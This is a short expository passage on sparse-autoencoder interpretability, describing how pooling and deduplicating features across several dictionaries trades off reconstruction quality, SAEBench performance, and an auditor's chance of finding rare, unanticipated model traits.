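Training several dictionaries reduces the risk of missing a trait by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from many runs, removed duplicates and built a new dictionary from the ones that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it rebuilt activations almost as well as a normal dictionary. It also remained competitive on *SAEBench* (2025), a standard set of tests that includes a measure of absorption. An auditor searching for unanticipated traits might prefer to keep the features that reappeared less often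 too, since a rare trait could be among them, but that would bring back many of the word fragments and accidental patterns that the selection removed.
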